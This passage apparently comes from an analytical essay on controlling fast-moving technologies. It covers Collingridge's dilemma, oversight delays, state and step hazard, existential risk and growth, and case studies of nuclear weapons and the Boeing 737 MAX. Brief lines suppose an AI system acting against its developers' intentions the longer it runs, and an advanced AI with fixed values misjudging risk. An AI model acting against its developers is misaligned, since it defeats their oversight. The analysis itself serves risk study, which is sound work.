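Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, a property he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the features he associated with technologies that lack this property: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the American space shuttle, among other cases.

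Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy also thinks that few technologies fit either half of the dilemma exactly. Forecasters in 1990 could say much more about the effects of electric cars than anyone in 1908 could about the effects of cars.

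If knowledge grows gradually, a modeller can look for the best time to intervene. Suppose the right correction is worth 100, and the chance that supervisors have identified it after *t* years is 1 − 0.8^*t*. Changing the technology costs 5 at the start and 30 percent more each year. If we ignore any harm done in the meantime, the best time to act is after about six years, when the expected gain is 50. If the cost rises by 60 percent a year instead, the best time is after about three years, when the expected gain is only 28, and after six years the cost exceeds the expected benefit.

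This calculation assumes that supervisors learn by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also covers learning by doing, where supervisors discover a technology's dangers only as developers scale it up. They then learn less by waiting, and learning more requires scaling up something that may be impossible to scale back. In the paper's model, the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on the technology's growth in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives.

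### How a technology becomes entrenched

Collingridge thought that technologies become entrenched because other technologies come to depend on them, so changing one means changing many. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power systems, called a similar process momentum. Society can shape a young system fairly easily, but once the system has trained engineers, expensive equipment and customers who rely on it, the influence runs mostly the other way. Unlike Ellul's autonomous technique, this momentum comes from people who would lose out if the system changed, and a crisis can still redirect it.

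The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how lock-in can result from ordinary choices. Suppose new users arrive in random order, half of them preferring design A and half design B. Each values their preferred design at 10 and the other at 8, and every existing user of a design adds 0.1 to its value. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and its lead can only grow. A subsidy of just over 1 persuades a newcomer who prefers B to choose it when A leads by 30 users, but the subsidy must exceed 98 when A leads by 1,000. Models should therefore make the cost of change rise with adoption, so a technology that spreads quickly leaves supervisors less time to act before change becomes expensive.

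Forecasts can also entrench a technology. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast appears correct. Competition narrows the choice of technology further when rivals all try to improve the same design and stop exploring others.

### The pacing problem in numbers

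Legal scholars write about the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. It credits the idea to Marchant and Moses. Deliberately slowing development, which Amodei calls pacing, is one possible answer.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, points out that public institutions have to observe a technology's effects, interpret them and respond. The oversight delay is the sum of the times these take. Suppose a government needs 6 months to notice a change, 6 to agree on what it means, and 18 to pass a rule and start enforcing it. If capability doubles every 7 months, the rule meets a technology 2^(30/7), or about 20, times as strong as the one that prompted it. Other delays and doubling times give these multiples:

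| Oversight delay | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 30 months | 181 | 20 | 5.7 |

Because the delay is in the exponent, a moderately shorter delay makes the multiple much smaller. Cutting the time to pass and enforce the rule from 18 months to 9 reduces the multiple from 20 to 8.

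Lawmakers could instead write the rule for the technology they expect to exist in 30 months, but a small error in the estimated doubling time then causes a large error in the forecast. If they expect a doubling every 7 months, they prepare for a 20-fold increase, but the actual increase would be 32-fold with a doubling time of 6 months and 13-fold with one of 8 months. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes another approach, "future-proof" legislation such as the European Union's AI Act, which builds in flexibility so the rules can change with the technology.

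A 20-fold increase in a capability measure does not necessarily mean 20 times the danger. Some rules, such as one that makes a company pay for the damage it causes, also remain useful as technology advances because they do not depend on capability.

### Correcting an old reading

Supervisors who respond continuously can still fail if their information is old. The simplest equation for this is

x′(t) = a·x(t) − b·x(t − τ)

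Here *x* is the amount by which a technology exceeds the level supervisors consider acceptable, and x′ is its rate of change. The excess grows at rate *a* if nobody intervenes. Supervisors push it down with strength *b*, but they respond to its value a time τ earlier.

Without a delay, any correction with *b* greater than *a* works. With a delay, the excess dies out only if *b* is greater than *a* and

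τ < arccos(a/b)/√(b² − a²),

with the angle in radians. This is a standard result, which Nishiguchi (2021), in *Stability region and critical delay*, derives for a more general equation.

Suppose, for example, that the excess doubles once a year without intervention, so *a* = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and that the correction is twice as strong as the growth, so *b* ≈ 1.39. The limit on the delay is then about 10.5 months. If the excess has been steady at 100 when the correction begins, with a six-month delay it falls to 15 after a year, overshoots to 9 below the acceptable level after 18 months, and then settles. With a twelve-month delay, the excess is zero after a year, but supervisors are still reacting to the old high readings, and after two years the technology is 123 below the acceptable level. Supervisors then relax too late, and each later swing is about 40 percent larger than the one before.

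A stronger correction shortens the delay that the system can tolerate:

| Strength of correction relative to growth | Longest tolerable delay, with doubling once a year |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 16.2 months |
| 1.5 times | 13.0 months |
| 2 times | 10.5 months |
| 3 times | 7.5 months |
| 5 times | 4.8 months |

As *b* falls towards *a*, the limit approaches 1/*a*, which is 1.44 doubling times, or 17.3 months in this example. The full stability condition, which Nishiguchi attributes to Hayes, implies that no correction works once the delay reaches 1/*a*, because any correction strong enough to keep up with the growth overshoots. If the excess doubles every 7 months, the absolute limit is about 10 months, and a 30-month delay is about three times that.

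Delay can destabilise the system even without growth, but growth makes the problem worse. According to *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016), stability without growth requires *b* times τ to stay below π/2. A correction of the same strength, 1.39 a year, would then tolerate a delay of 13.6 months instead of 10.5.

The limit of 1.44 doubling times applies only to supervisors who respond in proportion to a single old reading. Supervisors who also know the growth rate and track their recent corrections can estimate the present level and respond to that, although errors in the growth rate will make the estimate wrong. The equation also assumes that a shortfall grows by itself as an excess does. This may be true of a product that people abandon once it falls behind, but not of scientific knowledge, which stays available after a ban. The equation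 is therefore more useful for comparing an oversight delay with a doubling time than for predicting the size of the swings.

### Danger per month and danger per step

Slowing development gives supervisors more time to respond, but it can also prolong exposure to danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of danger, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of having a technology at a given level, and it builds up the longer the technology stays at that level. For example, an AI system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer they run it. Step hazard is the danger of each advance, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

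Slower development adds months of state hazard but leaves the total step hazard unchanged. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues.

Suppose a technology needs ten more steps. Each step adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard, and each month adds 0.002. At two months per step, the total is 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24, so the chance of disaster by the last step is 1 − e^(−0.24), or 21 percent. At four months per step, the chance rises to 24 percent. If safety researchers use the extra time to halve both hazards throughout, the chance falls to 13 percent.

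The benefit of slowing down therefore depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. In Gan's main scenario, the final AI model without protection would carry about 57 times the monthly hazard that a proposed ceiling allows, so the hazard would have to be halved almost six times. If a company used all of its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take about 17. If the research were half as productive, reaching the ceiling would take 34 months, which is longer than the 30 months the scenario allows for the entire development.

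Whether a pause helps can depend on which kind of danger the model includes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes state hazard whenever the leading firm is above the moving safety threshold, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* the danger comes only from further development.

### Whether faster growth can be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply this distinction to civilisation as a whole. They study existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. In their first model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The total danger is then

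∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA,

which adds up, over all levels, the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. Passing through every level twice as fast halves the total. If later levels do not become safe enough for the total to be finite, a catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary acceleration does not change that. Stopping at a level with any hazard at all also makes a catastrophe certain eventually.

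In their second model, later levels might be safer because people get richer. Extra consumption then matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they are willing to spend more on safety. The hazard can therefore rise at first and fall later, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve in economics. In their numerical example, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

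The result changes if the danger comes from the steps. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard per year by 2^ζ but halves the number of years, so the total hazard is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ = 1, each experiment is equally dangerous however many others happen at the same time, and speed doesn't affect the total. Doubling the speed raises the total by 41 percent if ζ = 1.5 and lowers it by 29 percent if ζ = 0.5.

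When both kinds of danger are present, there can be a speed that minimises the total risk. Suppose each level of technology carries a state hazard of 1 percent a year and a step hazard of 0.25 percent a year times the square of the speed. At *v* levels a year, the danger per level is 1/*v* + 0.25*v* percent. It is lowest, at 1 percent, when the speed is two levels a year, and rises to 1.25 percent at one or four levels a year. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the speed with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

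This conclusion is about whether a catastrophe ever happens, so one next year counts the same as one in ten thousand years. A comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if the present risk is low and the coming peak is very high. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year now, and reaching permanent safety means passing through 50 years at 1 percent. The chance of catastrophe during those 50 years is 39 percent. Stagnation is safer over any period shorter than 500 years, but riskier over longer periods. A society could also wait for a century and then go ahead with better protection.

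According to *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier version of the model, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that it treats safety policy as a single decision by all of humanity. If rivals race and ignore the danger they impose on others, growing wealth may not lead to more safety. According to *Summary*, an online digest of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the earlier version tied risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 model withstands Thorstad's criticism. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers economies run by a very advanced AI, which might underestimate the risk if its values became fixed before anyone realised that growth was dangerous.

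Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that their argument holds only if all technologies, including protective ones, speed up together. In their example, safety measures improve only as time passes, and the hazard rate is *A*/(1 + *t*)². If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total hazard is 2, which leaves a 14 percent chance of survival. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Late oversight resembles this example, because legislatures and courts do not work faster when laboratories do. The case for acceleration is weakest where protection depends on such institutions, and stronger where the same progress also produces the protection, as vaccine research may do for pandemics.

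### Accidents that leave no time to intervene

Sometimes operators have only minutes to prevent an accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties of a system. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators do not expect and cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each event quickly triggers the next, and operators have little room to stop, wait or find a substitute. Perrow argued that when a system has both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however competent the operators are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare.

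His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency cooling. They took more than two hours to close off the leak, and by then the core was overheating.

A modeller can represent tight coupling by comparing the time operators need with the time they have. Suppose operators need 10 minutes to understand a fault and respond, and irreversible damage occurs at random with a constant hazard rate. If the damage occurs after an hour on average, they respond too late in 15 percent of cases. If it occurs after 5 minutes on average, as it might in a fast automated system like the markets in the 2010 flash crash, they respond too late in 86 percent of cases.

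Adding safeguards helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If two safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. If one in ten of those failures has a cause that disables both, they fail together about eleven times as often. Perrow warned that safeguards can also make a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail. He also saw a conflict in managing complex, tightly coupled systems, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures set from above.

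Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley replied to Perrow with studies of what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. Examples include US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Staff in these organisations train constantly and report their own mistakes, and in an emergency the person who knows most may take over regardless of rank. An organisation can thus follow strict procedures in normal times and improvise when it has to, a combination Perrow had considered very difficult.

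These studies show that dangerous work can have a very good safety record, but they are weaker evidence that the same practices would make other systems safe. The researchers chose organisations that were already successful, so they could not tell how often others with similar practices had failed. The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues also argued that some of these systems are not tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct an error.

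Crews on a carrier also repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly. If a crew needed two years of practice to become reliable and its equipment doubled in capability every seven months, the equipment would be about eleven times as capable by the time the crew had mastered the original version. Drills could show whether the crew's skills carry over to the newer version and how quickly the crew responds to unfamiliar faults.

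## Testing the models on nuclear weapons

Almost any model can explain an episode once the outcome is known. A modeller who wants history to count as a test should therefore answer the same questions for every case, in this order:

1. Which loop is supposed to drive development: a rival's progress, the technology's own results, or pressure from inside one country?
2. Who are the competitors, and what does each gain by arriving first?
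3. What did each believe about the others at the time, whether or not it was true?
4. Who oversaw the development, and how quickly could they notice a problem and act?
5. What does the model predict, and which outcome would count against it?
6. What happened?

Studying only technologies that escaped control can make rivalry look like the cause when it isn't. Suppose a historian finds intense rivalry in 16 of 20 such technologies. If 64 of the 80 technologies that stayed under control also involved intense rivalry, the share is 80 percent in both groups, and rivalry doesn't predict which technologies escape control. Nuclear weapons are a famous case, chosen partly for their danger, so the test has to give treaties and reductions as much weight as build-ups.

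### The Manhattan Project without its rival

Fear of Germany drove the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret memorandum by seven of the project's scientists in Chicago, named German work on such a weapon as the main motive for the American effort. If rivalry alone kept the project going, it should have slowed or stopped once Germany was no longer a rival.

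Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, drew that conclusion himself. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that by the end of 1944 Germany had evidently abandoned its bomb project, and that he then asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany had given up. The scientists who stayed tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

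The news did not reach everyone at once. Franck and his colleagues wrote that they had feared a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe. Even so, Germany surrendered about ten weeks before the first nuclear test.

When Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, they most often said they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. None of the reasons he lists involves a race with Germany, although this is one man's recollection, four decades later, of people he disagreed with.

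A defender of the race model could answer that the Soviet Union had taken Germany's place. Rotblat remembers General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, saying at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat does not vouch for the exact words. Rivalry with the Soviet Union could explain why the project continued but hardly why it hurried, since Franck and colleagues thought other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The war with Japan better explains the hurry in 1945.

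The Franck Report's prediction of an arms race is also a rare forecast that historians can check. The report warned that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with some help from espionage. The report also held that countries wanted an agreement and only a lack of trust stood in the way, which is a stag hunt in the terms of the one-shot models. It proposed showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island, then putting uranium under international control, with real inspections because no country would stake its existence on other countries' signatures.

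Their advice came too late. They finished on 11 June 1945, but the official Interim Committee had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning (Nuclear Museum, *The Franck Report*, 2017).

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test helps modellers separate reaction from momentum because within days it changed what American leaders believed about their rival. In response, the Atomic Energy Commission (1949), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, reviewed its entire programme. It paid particular attention to the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to ignite a far larger fusion explosion.

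Work on the Super went slowly from 1946 to 1949, mainly because nobody knew how to study the fusion reaction in a laboratory, according to the Nuclear Museum. The slow years are therefore poor evidence that a country without a rival takes its time. But this obstacle remained when the work became a priority. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported in August, months after the decision to go ahead, that it was still impossible to say whether any such weapon was feasible. Since no breakthrough had prompted the decision, the Soviet bomb is the most likely trigger.

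The commission's scientific advisers had opposed a crash programme. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present advised against the effort. But the same report recommended studies of how to produce more bomb material and more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

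Six members wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and argued that building it would not stop the Soviets from doing the same. If the Soviets used one, they argued, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. In RAND's game of two countries, this is a claim about payoffs. If accelerating lowers a country's payoff by 20, and a country that holds back wins 20 percent of the time against one that accelerates, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only when coming first is worth at least 67 more than coming second. The committee's majority thought that the difference was small, while supporters of the bomb thought it was enormous. The model shows that this difference matters, but not how large it was.

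The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge. They thought the United States could very probably detect a rival's test even without inspectors. Mutual restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* depends on a similar condition, that each side can detect a breach soon enough to respond.

President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950, and the United States tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion in August 1953 and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The committee's majority had therefore been too relaxed when it doubted that the Soviets were certain to develop a hydrogen bomb within a decade.

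Herbert York, a physicist who had helped run the weapons laboratory at Livermore, nevertheless judged the rejected advice basically correct. He reached this view in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, after the government declassified the committee's report. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the pledge would probably have failed. The majority's argument could still hold, because it relied on atomic bombs for retaliation and did not require Soviet restraint. Nobody made the offer, so we cannot tell from this case whether a pause would have lasted.

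### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and American officials began to fear that it would soon have many more of them than the United States. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a secret history written for the CIA, set the forecasts beside the number of launchers that later analysis established. Together with *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the estimate that ended the controversy, their history gives these figures for Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in mid-1961:

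| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Low end of the range | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The majority's forecast of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts had very little evidence. By April 1960 a working group had evaluated about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. CIA officers calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and could not explain why they saw no sign of them. But American spy planes had not covered much of the country, so the lack of evidence did not rule out a large programme. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles.

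The services' errors in estimating Soviet arms tended to match their own interests. After February 1960 the Air Force, which would operate most of any new American missiles, always gave the highest figure, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which according to Parkinson and Potter supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force also had supporters in the Senate, including John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson. The United States was therefore reacting to estimates that came partly from organisations that stood to gain from the reaction.

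Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap. The first usable film came back in August 1960, and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told his Western handlers in spring 1961 that the gap was a hoax. According to Military Wiki, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in February 1961 that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. The oversight delay was almost four years, from the first alarming estimate in December 1957 to the correction of September 1961.

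The correction offers a second test of whether the American build-up was driven by reaction to Soviet forces or by its own momentum. Using the middle of each range, the estimated number of Soviet missiles fell by about 90 percent, so the part of the build-up that responded to it should have fallen by about as much. Instead, the number of American ICBMs rose from 40 in 1961 to 1,054 in 1967.

American planners could fairly say that they were building with future Soviet forces in mind. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* estimated that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 and could then add 100 or possibly 150 a year. Starting from 125 and adding 150 a year, they would have had about 725 by mid-1967, still well short of the American total. It also estimated that they had 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, mostly aimed at Europe, which gave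 the United States and its allies another reason to arm. Rivalry explains why there was a build-up, but its size owes a good deal to the Air Force, Congress and a president who had campaigned on the missile gap.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen device, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Only 40 percent of the lithium in the fuel was the type the designers were counting on, and they did not realise how much the fuel as a whole would contribute to the yield. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

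*Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that the designers had calculated that the yield could be as high as about 15 megatons, and that the task force had that figure 11 days before the test. The task force's scientific commander, William Ogle, had based the safe distance for aircraft on an even higher figure, which may have saved lives. The test is therefore not a simple case of a technology used before its makers understood it.

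Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that the fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even if the yield had been as expected. The width of the mushroom cloud depends only weakly on yield, and a later 7-megaton test produced one of similar size. The winds differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, which was a normal error, but the plan had too little margin for it. The task force had learned to explode devices on barges to reduce fallout, but it put Bravo on a reef, accepting more fallout, because the scientists needed instruments on land.

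Two models fit parts of this history. Each new design carried a step hazard, and advisers had noted in 1949 that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Oversight was also late, since fallout reached nearby islands within hours but people on Utirik were still waiting for evacuation on 3 March. The evidence for race pressure is weaker. Everything was ready on 27 and 28 February, when the winds would have been somewhat better, but the testers were under orders not to fire before 1 March, so haste was not the problem there. After Bravo succeeded, the scientists cancelled another test because its design was now obsolete, although the device was already assembled and had cost a great deal of money.

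### Limits, reductions and a failed forecast

Public anger over the 1954 Bravo test contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, so weapons development continued. In effect, governments removed much of a hazard externality, the fallout on other people, and kept the part of testing that benefited them.

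In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and limited defences against missiles. The limit on defences fits Richardson's model, because defences on one side give the other a reason to build more missiles. But the freeze did not cover warheads, and both countries put several on each missile. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads.

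By January 2026 the total had fallen by about 83 percent, to 12,187 warheads, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*. In the unstable version of Richardson's model, runaway arms levels never fall unless a coefficient or a grievance changes. The reductions began while the Soviet Union still existed, which is evidence that governments can reverse a race. However, much of the fall came after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the end of a rival is a less encouraging reason for the decline.

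The world total also hides what each side did, as it did before 1914. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and shrank to about 23,000 by 1986, while the Soviet stockpile grew roughly fivefold to about 40,000. If each country had simply responded to the size of the other's stockpile, the two would not have moved in opposite directions for 19 years. Warhead counts are a crude measure, though, because the United States was retiring old warheads while making its missiles more accurate.

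The number of nuclear states has grown slowly. In March 1963, when there were four, Kennedy feared that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today, not counting South Africa, which built a few bombs and then dismantled them. This slow growth counts against any model in which each new nuclear state makes the next more likely, whatever governments do. It doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, because Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts at control failed. Like von Foerster's population formula, his forecast was partly a call to act.

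### Arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, note that the two countries had had such limits for decades, and mention a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits for a time. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and no talks were under way. In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

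The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the three leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and made no commitment to cut arsenals. China has long resisted formal talks because its arsenal is much smaller. China has about 620 warheads, up from 600 a year earlier, while the United States and Russia hold almost 86 percent of the world's total.

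In the race models, losing the information the treaty provided may matter as much as losing its limits. The treaty required both countries to declare their deployed forces, and Kristensen and Korda can no longer use those declarations. Satellites make a repeat of 1960 unlikely, but launchers are easier to count from satellite images than the warheads inside them. A third large power also makes Richardson's stability condition harder to meet.

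Warhead counts do not show a runaway so far. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use was about 130 higher in January 2026 than a year earlier, partly because researchers revised their estimate for Russia. That count predates the treaty's expiry, so it does not reflect any effect of the expiry. Industrial problems are also slowing both countries. The new American ICBM is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost, and Russia's is more than eight years late. Richardson's term for fatigue and expense leaves out this kind of delay, which depends more on factories and contractors than on the size of the arsenal.

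### Rivalry or internal politics

| Episode | Model that fits best | Role of internal politics |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944–45 | A race explains the start but not the last months | Large: curiosity, careers and the war with Japan kept it going |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Escalation, set off by the Soviet test | Moderate: the president chose between rival views of the payoffs |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Escalation against an imagined arsenal | Large: the services shaped the estimates, and building continued after the correction |
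| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Step hazard and late oversight | Small in the accident itself |
| Treaties and reductions | A repeated race in which each side can observe the other | Large: public protest in 1963, and Soviet collapse after 1991 |

In these episodes, American leaders sharply revised their estimate of a rival's weapons three times. They sped up their own programme within five months of the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. But they kept their programmes going after learning in 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and in 1961 that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than they had thought. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but Richardson's equations cannot produce this pattern, because they apply the same coefficient whether the rival's arms rise or fall.

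A modeller could use two coefficients instead. Suppose a country adds 0.5 units for every unit its rival gains, but gives up only 0.1 for every unit its rival loses. If the rival adds 100 units and then scraps them, the country ends up with 40 more than it started with. Repeated false alarms would then enlarge the country's arsenal, even if each one was later corrected.

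## Testing the models on aircraft, financial markets and biology

In the nuclear cases, governments developed the technology and intended it to be dangerous. A modeller can ask the same questions about civilian fields, where competitors want money or scientific credit and a disaster would be an accident.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, a short-haul airliner with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes Boeing's response. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 and that a new aircraft was probably the right answer. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought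 only from Boeing for more than a decade, reportedly phoned to say that he was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. In July the airline ordered 260 Airbus aircraft and committed to 100 re-engined 737s. Boeing launched the 737 MAX on 30 August with commitments for 496 aircraft. One analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new design $10 billion.

The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and on 29 October 2018 a false reading set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing all 157 people on board.

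The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, delegates much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees with this delegated authority knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash.

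The committee also found heavy schedule pressure. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. To save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one set of tests on the aircraft's electronics. In 2018, a factory supervisor told a manager that the military would stop production over such safety problems. The manager allegedly answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

Democratic staff wrote the report, and AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* objects that the report's finding about competition with Airbus relies on general press articles. The clock and the lost test hours come from an interview with a Boeing manager and from company documents, so there is stronger evidence that schedule pressure existed than that Airbus caused it. Boeing's 787 programme was under similar pressure, and regulators grounded that aircraft in 2013 after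 battery fires. Airbus was in the same race but had no comparable pair of crashes, partly because the A320 sits higher off the ground and had more room for large engines. The rivalry explains Boeing's 2011 decision to modify an old design better than it explains the failure of MCAS.

### Would a speed–safety model have predicted the crashes?

Whether haste paid depends on what Boeing stood to gain and lose. The committee cites an estimate that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each 737 MAX. If a more careful programme had lost it 200 orders, Boeing would have forgone $2.7 billion, at $13.5 million each. By early 2020 the crashes had cost it nearly $19 billion. On these figures, haste would have paid only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about 14 percentage points (2.7/19).

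Counting the harm to others changes this threshold little. Valuing each of the 346 lives at $10 million, roughly the figure American transport officials use, adds about $3.5 billion to the losses and lowers the threshold to 12 points. There was a hazard externality, but a company that accurately weighed only its own losses would have made nearly the same choice as one that weighed everyone's. The other one-shot models would therefore have predicted the crashes only if they included the possibility that Boeing was wrong about the danger.

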